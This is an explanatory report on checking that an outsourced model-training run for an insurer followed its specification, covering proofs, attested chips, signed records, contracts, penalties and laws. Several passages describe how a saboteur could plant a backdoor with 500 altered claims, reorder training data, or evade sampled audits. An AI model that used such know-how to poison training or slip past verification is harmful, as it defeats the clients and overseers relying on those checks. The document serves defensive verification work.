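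These figures come from tests by Akgül and colleagues, who don't name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. That makes the proving times hard to compare with VeriLoRA's. They estimate that proving time depends mainly on the number of trained weights and the length of the text. But every example still passes through the frozen weights, so a larger model would probably take longer.

At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 47 hours. But the tests used batches of 64, and the insurer's run uses batches of 256. If proving time grows in proportion to batch size, as Peng and colleagues report for VeriML, proving the insurer's run would take about eight days.

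### Applying the policy to the insurer's order

Suppose the insurer sets maximums of 2,048,000 claims, 384,000 general examples and 128,000 safety examples. These add up to 2.56 million, exactly the number of examples in 10,000 full batches. If the provider has to prove all 10,000 steps, it can't use fewer examples of one kind, such as safety examples, without exceeding the maximum for another.

A slightly looser limit would undo this. If the insurer raised the limit on claims by 5%, the provider could replace 102,400 safety examples with claims, leaving only 25,600.

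The fully shuffled run would still pass, because the insurer's run is a single epoch and its totals are correct. To rule that run out, the insurer has to declare the two phases as separate epochs with their own limits:

| Steps | Claims | General | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8,000 | 2,048,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,001 to 10,000 | 0 | 384,000 | 128,000 |

The shuffled run would now break a limit of zero in its first batch. But the provider could still put all the safety examples into 500 consecutive steps of the second phase. Public sampling prevents this if the rule draws exactly 64 safety examples for each batch. It also catches a provider who repeats 12,800 safety examples ten times, which the limits alone would not detect because every repetition counts towards the total.

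VFT would also stop a saboteur from adding 500 claims to the run, a change that tests of the finished model tend to miss. Those claims aren't in the committed dataset, so the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for any step that used them. The saboteur would instead have to add them before the provider commits to the data. The insurer can prevent this for its own claims by computing the fingerprint of those claims itself.

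### A proposal for frontier runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to prove parts of much larger runs. During training, the provider would publish fingerprints of intermediate results from every layer. Devices on the network would separately fingerprint the data passing between machines, so the provider couldn't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. An auditor would later choose steps to check, and the provider would repeat each step's calculation and prove that it matches the fingerprints. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the graphics processors actually performed.

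Even for a chosen step, the provider would prove only a random sample of the results. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 entries includes no wrong entries is 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. For a model with 405 billion weights, sampling reduces the proof of one step from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. At the speed assumed in the proposal, 1,024 processors would need about seven hours to produce the proof, instead of about 170 years.

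Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and that the checks would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training, though their detailed table gives about 2–10%. They measured only the largest component, the slowdown from making results exactly repeatable, and projected the rest. When eight processors trained a model with 7 billion weights, the slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192. The total excludes the extra slowdown when a run uses tensor parallelism, for which the current repeatable settings reduce communication speed between processors by 64–89%.

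The proposal doesn't yet cover RL, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. It lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a complete language model in a graphics processor's own arithmetic. Nobody has done this, even at the target size of just a million weights, and failure would mean redesigning the method. The 36-month timeline is therefore a research goal that depends on solving this problem.

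The sampling would also miss small changes that VFT would catch. If a trainer secretly used 10% more data than it declared, 49 random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of finding some of the undeclared data. It would take about 23,600 checks to have the same chance of finding one of 500 claims added to the insurer's 2.56 million. The proposal is mainly meant to enforce legal limits on the total computing used in training, and exceeding those limits by a meaningful amount is much harder to hide.

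### Proof of procedure or certificate of result

A proof that the provider followed the specification does not show that the model is good. If the insurer specified training on outdated claims, the proof would be valid but the model would be outdated. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, study a certificate that instead shows that a model is valid for the checker's own population, whatever data the trainer used.

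The method applies to algorithms that learn by querying averages over a population, such as the average gradient at the current weights. Each query can depend on the earlier answers. The trainer publishes the model with all the queries and answers. The checker then re-runs the algorithm with those answers to confirm that it makes the same queries and produces the same model. Finally, the checker estimates each average from its own data. If the published answers are close enough to these estimates, the algorithm's guarantee holds for the checker's population, even if the trainer's data came from somewhere else.

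The checker needs much less data than the trainer. Someone who chooses questions by looking at earlier answers from the same data gradually fits the quirks of that data, and needs more of it to compensate. The checker has all the questions in advance. For *k* questions and a permitted error of τ, the amounts of data grow roughly as

- √*k* / τ² for the trainer
- log *k* / τ² for the checker

With 10,000 questions, √*k* is 100 and the natural logarithm of *k* is about 9, so the checker needs about a tenth of the data, ignoring constant factors. It doesn't save any computing, because it has to re-run the algorithm.

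Ngo and Kim's result is theoretical, and it doesn't cover the insurer's run. Their construction works when an algorithm draws fresh random numbers only a few times, but ordinary training draws a new random batch at every step.

The distinction still helps a client decide what to ask for. If the insurer only wants to know how often the model decides its customers' claims correctly, it can test the model on claims it kept back. If it can't get the weights, it could ask for a proof that the reported score came from running the committed model on the agreed test data. A certificate like Ngo and Kim's can guarantee things that a test score can't, such as that the model is close to the best of its type.

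The insurer needs a proof of procedure for requirements that its own data can't test. If the 500 altered claims plant a backdoor whose trigger phrase almost never appears in real claims, the averages barely change, and a certificate of the result could still be valid. The insurer also needs a proof of procedure if the law or a contract prohibits the use of certain data, because a model trained on that data would break the rule even if it were accurate.

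### How a protected chip signs for a run

Attested hardware avoids the cost of proofs because the machine does its calculations in the ordinary way. A small protected chip keeps a record of what the machine loaded and then signs it. A common type, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), is present in most servers. A training run with a TPM would go roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, beginning with the most basic, and adds the fingerprint to a register in the chip. Programs can add to this register but can't erase earlier entries.
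2. The training software adds fingerprints of its code, settings and data.
3. When training ends, it adds the fingerprint of the finished weights.
4. The chip signs the contents of the register with a secret key that never leaves it.
5. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected.

The client can interpret a match only if it knows what the approved program does, so somebody has to read the code first.

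Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe AICert, a demonstration of this method. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built it with the security company Mithril Security. AICert fine-tunes a model on graphics processors in Microsoft's Azure cloud and produces a signed certificate that links the finished weights to the code, the data and the amount of computing used.

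It was an early prototype that worked only for fine-tuning, only on Azure and only with data publicly available online, which would exclude the insurer's claims data. No outside party had audited it. A certificate can show that a file with a certain fingerprint went into the training, but not that the file was harmless. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they later acknowledge, accurately, that the project hadn't addressed how to detect poisoned data.

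### Graphics processors and physical access

A TPM records what a machine loaded but, unlike a secure enclave, doesn't shield the calculation from interference afterwards. Peng and colleagues list the main weaknesses of enclaves as limited memory, design flaws and information leaks through side effects such as timing. The client also has to trust the manufacturer.

Enclaves for large models have so far tended to cover only part of the work. AFTUNE uses one to replay small blocks of a run. Akgül and colleagues put VFT's batch selection and training wrapper in an enclave, which made training 3–6% slower. The zero-knowledge proof covered the gradients and other intermediate results, which stayed outside the enclave. This division is sensible because the enclave can confirm with little overhead which program ran, and the proof checks the numbers.

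Some graphics processors now have built-in protections, such as Nvidia's Confidential Compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wanted to use it to fingerprint the data that passes between processors inside one machine, which their network devices can't monitor. They found that it lacks the interface and speed this requires.

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some hardware protections. Physical attacks are a bigger problem in outsourced training than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer often worries mostly about other customers or remote intruders, who can't touch the machine. A client that outsources training is checking the provider itself, and if the provider owns the machines, it can open them in private and take as long as it likes.

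The client can reduce this risk by requiring the provider to rent its machines from a separate cloud company. A dishonest provider would then need that company's help or a way to break the protection remotely. AICert had this arrangement, but it used a virtual TPM, which is software supplied by the cloud company, so its certificates are only as trustworthy as Azure. For the most demanding uses, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer recording devices that the auditor owns and installs. They also object that only a few companies make the protected chips, which could be unacceptable in an agreement between rival countries. The insurer has less reason to worry, because a chip maker gains nothing from a badly trained claims model.

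### Bad data and outside rewards

A proof or a signature can confirm that the provider trained on an example labelled "safety", but the label may be wrong. The provider could fill the safety category with 128,000 useless examples, commit to them and train on them exactly as specified. This risk applies mainly to data that the provider or its suppliers wrote.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: the policy could name a public program that flags unsuitable examples, and the provider would prove that the program flags less than a set share of a random sample. This should catch a category full of junk if the program can detect it, but would miss 500 well-written false claims, because a sample would contain few of them and each would look normal.

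In the insurer's RL phase, the scores matter as much as the data. If the grader runs on another company's server, a protected training machine can sign the scores it received but can't attest to how that server produced them. Proving the weight update leaves the same gap as replaying it, because both methods use the scores as inputs without checking where they came from.

To close this gap, the proof or the protected hardware must also cover the grader and the simulated claims system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a proof for which the provider would commit to the random seeds, so that the model's attempts are repeatable, and write a simple scoring rule into the specification. If the grader is a trained model, its training would need its own proof. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can check the answer. A fixed rule could also do part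 of the insurer's grading, by comparing the payment with the correct amount. Judging the written explanation probably requires a model, and a proof that the provider trained that model as specified wouldn't show that it can recognise a good explanation.

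## Contracts, records and audits

Replays, proofs and signed statements all depend on the provider keeping files and opening its machines to inspection. The client can insist on both before the job starts, but it has little leverage once it has paid. A contract can also settle questions that technical checks can't, such as who pays for retraining if someone finds a fault a year later.

### Terms that make deviations visible

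A client can test each line of its specification by asking which record would show a breach. "Each batch from step 8,001 to step 10,000 contains exactly 64 safety examples" is easy to check against a list of batches, while "Safety training comes last" leaves room for argument. The insurer should also write down rules that its own staff would take for granted, such as keeping the model's reasoning away from the grader. If the specification includes both code and a written description, the contract should specify which one prevails when they disagree, since SmolLM3's seed bug was in the code. The provider should report the value it used for any setting on "auto".

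A contract can require the provider to log every change during a run, with its step number, the old and new values and the reason, and to ask for approval before changing anything the specification sets. Banning all changes would be unworkable because machines fail and software needs repairs. Under these terms, a provider that replaced its data loader partway through a run, as SmolLM3's team did, would have to report it.

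How long the provider should keep the training record depends on the size of the files. Suppose the insurer's model has 4 billion weights, the provider trains all of them, and the optimiser stores two more numbers for each. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 48 gigabytes. The starting checkpoint and one every 100 steps come to about 4.8 terabytes, while the settings, seeds and batch lists take up only megabytes. The contract can set two periods, perhaps a year for the checkpoints and the model's whole working life for the small files. A few weeks would be too short for the checkpoints, because nobody can replay a step without them and a problem can go unnoticed for months, as Irregular's open connection did for six.

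If the provider uses subcontractors, the client can require it to name them, let the client refuse new ones, and include the same terms on records and access in every subcontract. Without those terms, the subcontractor that built the simulated claims system has no duty to show the insurer anything.

A contract can borrow its terms for auditors from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law that requires audits of large AI developers. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars pay that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. To protect trade secrets, the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Reading on site works for documents, but an auditor who can't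 take checkpoints away also needs the right to replay training steps there.

### Asking about past runs

A fault may be discovered long after delivery, in another client's job. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, addresses this problem for companies that buy tests of AI systems. Its author proposes that the tester keep a dated record of every run, warn clients about faults in shared infrastructure, and trace old runs on request.

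The record would include the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the model's configuration and the location of the stored evidence. For training, it would also need the versions of the training code, data loader and grader.

Incident clauses usually cover only the client's own job. Under the proposal, the tester would also have to report a serious fault found during someone else's test if the client's runs had used the same configuration. The report would list the affected runs and dates, the safeguard that failed, and the evidence that the tester had and hadn't examined.

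Suppose the insurer's provider trained its model in May and discovers in November that versions 2.3 to 2.6 of the provider's grading software passed the model's reasoning to the grader. If the provider logged the software version for each job, a quick search shows whether the insurer's run was affected. If it didn't, somebody has to work that out from whatever records remain. According to the commentary, this often goes badly because the logs have expired, the team that ran the job doesn't maintain the software, or nobody recorded which jobs ran with a given change.

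A training contract should include the terms of a testing contract and also specify who pays to retrain and retest the model after a faulty run. This extra term is needed because a faulty training run has already changed the model's weights, whereas a tester can just repeat a faulty test.

### Signed files

A log entry that reads "grader version 2.5" is of little use if someone can alter that version later. If the provider signs the file's fingerprint, anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

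The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of where photos and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets, software and models. The record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients", each with its own fingerprint. A checkpoint's record lists the previous checkpoint and the training data, so the records form a chain.

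For software, the guidance builds on SPDX, a standard format for listing a program's components. SPDX 2.3 lists have no signature, so an attacker could replace a component and update its fingerprint in the list to match. Signing the list prevents this.

These records can expose honest mistakes. If the provider loaded an earlier release of the insurer's starting model, that release's fingerprint would appear among the ingredients. But the provider writes the record, so it could list the insurer's claims file, sign the record and then train on a copy with 500 altered claims. Every signature would still be valid, because a signature shows only which file the provider declared. The guidance overstates the protection when it describes a model trained on protected data and software as ready for "secure predictions", because somebody can tamper with a file before anyone signs it.

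The order of the data needs its own record, because the specified run and the shuffled run use the same dataset and a signature on the dataset can't distinguish them. C2PA recognises that an attacker can sabotage a model by changing the order of its training data, and its guidance allows separate records for individual batches. A signed list of batches with step numbers is enough to tell the two runs apart, if the list is true. If a replay later contradicts the list, the provider can't deny having signed it, which helps the client claim a penalty.

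### When a penalty deters

Suppose that stopping at step 9,000 saves the provider $20,000, and the contract sets a penalty of $200,000. If the client detects the shortcut with probability *p*, the provider can expect to lose 200,000 × *p* on average. Stopping early stops being profitable when

*p* > 20,000 / 200,000 = 10%

A provider that stops at step 9,000 leaves out a tenth of the steps. One randomly chosen replay has a 10% chance of landing on a missing step, and two have a 19% chance. Reaching 95% takes 29 replays, so deterring this provider takes much less work than reliably catching it. OVIG's modelled audit had a 23% chance of catching five altered stretches, so the deposit it needs has to exceed about 4.3 times what the provider could save by altering them.

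These thresholds assume that the client can collect the penalty. If the provider is abroad or close to bankruptcy, and the chance of collecting is only one in four, the expected penalty falls to $50,000 and the threshold rises to 40%. If the provider has only $15,000 in assets, a $20,000 saving is still profitable even when detection is certain. Courts in some countries may also refuse to enforce a penalty far above the client's loss. Holding back part of the fee, or having a third party hold a deposit, avoids most of these problems.

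The penalty might not deter a saboteur. If 500 altered claims would let a fraud ring collect $5 million, the gain would be 25 times the penalty, and the fraud would be profitable even if detection were certain. If an employee altered the claims without the provider's knowledge, the provider would pay the penalty, not the employee.

Penalties also can't deter a mistake that nobody has noticed, though they may encourage a provider to check its work more carefully. Once the provider discovers the mistake, a penalty can even discourage it from reporting. Suppose the correction costs $30,000. If the $200,000 penalty applies even to self-reported faults, reporting costs $230,000 for certain, while hiding the fault costs that much only if the client finds it. The provider then has no financial reason to report. If it pays only for the correction when it reports a fault, reporting costs $30,000 and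 hiding costs $230,000 × *p* on average, where *p* is the chance that the client finds the fault. Reporting is then cheaper if *p* is above 13%. The insurer should therefore reserve the large penalty for faults that the provider knew about and concealed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

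A signatory describes the main training stages, methods and key design choices in a recommended 400 words. The form's sample answer names the optimiser, two training stages and the number of passes through the data in each. At that level of detail, the insurer's run could be described as "one pass through claims, general and safety examples", which would also be true of the shuffled run.

The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this description. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it, but they do get the names of any models it was built from and the general types of data source. They can also ask for further information needed to understand the model's abilities and limits, which signatories normally provide within 14 days. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect them from unintended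 alterations. These records don't show that the company trained the model as described.

The code also asks for a "model spec", which is less like a training specification than its name suggests. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this document covers how the finished model should behave, including which principles take priority and which topics the model should refuse.

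The Illinois act requires an outside audit every year. Similar laws in California and New York lack this requirement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any fine-tuning and RL. By a common estimate of six operations per weight per token, SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³, or 500 times less. The insurer's model would also fall far below the threshold. Outsourcing the training of a model above the threshold doesn't remove the duty, because the act covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" one.

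The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework, the published document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor's report has to describe "material deviations" from the act's requirements. The audit could still cover the training indirectly, because the act requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework included a rule against showing the model's reasoning to the grader, the auditor would have to consider whether the developer had followed it.

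The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping a safeguard could save a company of this size more than $1 million, in which case the fine alone wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the act, so a client can't use it against a developer.

Neither the EU's Transparency Chapter nor the Illinois act requires evidence that a training run followed its specification. A client who wants that evidence has to require it in the contract.

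### Inspecting training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes combining an audit with replay so that governments could check that companies, or other countries, obey rules about large training runs. The trainer keeps a "training transcript", which is essentially a training record.

A government has no delivered model to compare with a training transcript, and it may not know that a run took place. Shavit therefore proposes that AI chips save copies of the weights in their memory at random moments and log a fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a transcript that accounts for each logged fingerprint. They also check the chips for physical tampering, which usually leaves visible damage.

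The sampling formula for altered examples also gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose a run occupies a tenth of an owner's chips for 30 days, and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. Each chip in the run then has a 95% chance of saving at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 9.5% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding evidence, however many chips the owner has. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

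The inspectors check a transcript by replaying parts of the run on a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The trainer first hands over only fingerprints of the files, then loads the files themselves inside the cluster. The inspectors learn whether the files match and whether the run obeyed the rules, but never see the data. They can keep some of their tests secret, because the trainer has to commit to a transcript before learning how they will examine it.

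Shavit designed the scheme for a "covert adversary", one that breaks a rule only when it can still appear compliant. A cost-cutting provider fits this description well. But he leaves open the central problem of how to make a false transcript reliably harder to produce than a true one. The trainer knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on forging another than the original run cost. Committing to the data in advance would help, but he sees no obvious way to do this for RL, where the data doesn't exist before the run.

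The scheme doesn't cover small runs like the insurer's, but if the insurer hired an outside auditor, the auditor could still use a trusted cluster to replay the run without seeing customers' claims or the provider's code.

### A plan for the insurer

The insurer can replay parts of its run, so it doesn't need a cryptographic proof. The plan below assumes the provider supplies the general and safety examples and trains a model with 4 billion weights. The staff times are rough estimates.

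| Check | Deviations it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the two phases, seeds, settings and permitted processors into the contract | Misreadings and missing settings | 2 days |
| Compare fingerprints of the starting model, code, grader and claims system with the approved versions | Wrong release, outdated policy rules | 1 day |
| Have a program compare every declared batch with the original claims and the schedule | Shuffling, wrong mix, repeated examples, altered claims in the declared data | 1 day |
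| Read 299 of the provider's examples | Faults in at least 1% of them | 2 days |
| Run test claims through the claims system and grader, try to reach the internet, and read 100 of the grader's inputs | Wrong rules, ignored explanations, open connections, exposed reasoning | 3 days |
| Replay five stretches of 100 steps | Undeclared data, wrong learning rate, early stopping, lower precision | 2 days, 5% of the run's computing, 4.8 terabytes of storage |
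| Test the delivered model on claims kept back and on requests it should refuse | Poor results, whatever the cause | 1 day |

Some of the test claims should be ones whose correct payment would be different under last year's rules. To test whether the grader reads the explanation, the insurer can submit the same correct payment with a good explanation and with none, and check that the scores differ.

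The insurer should choose three of the five stretches deliberately. The first 100 steps show whether training began from the right model, steps 8,001 to 8,100 show whether the learning rate and the data changed on time, and the last 100 show whether training reached the end. The insurer should pick the other two at random after the provider has committed to its checkpoints, because a provider could guess the first three.

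These replays would almost certainly catch 500 altered claims scattered through the first phase, but would probably miss them if they were all in two batches. An insurer worried about this could require attested hardware rented from a separate cloud company, which would probably cost less than replaying most of the run.

For a small order, the insurer could skip the replay. The other checks take about ten days of work and should expose most honest mistakes. Replay is worth the money when the provider could save a lot by cheating. The two random stretches have about a one-in-five chance of landing on a fault that covers a tenth of the run, so to make a $20,000 saving unprofitable, the insurer would have to hold back about $100,000 of the fee until the replay is finished.
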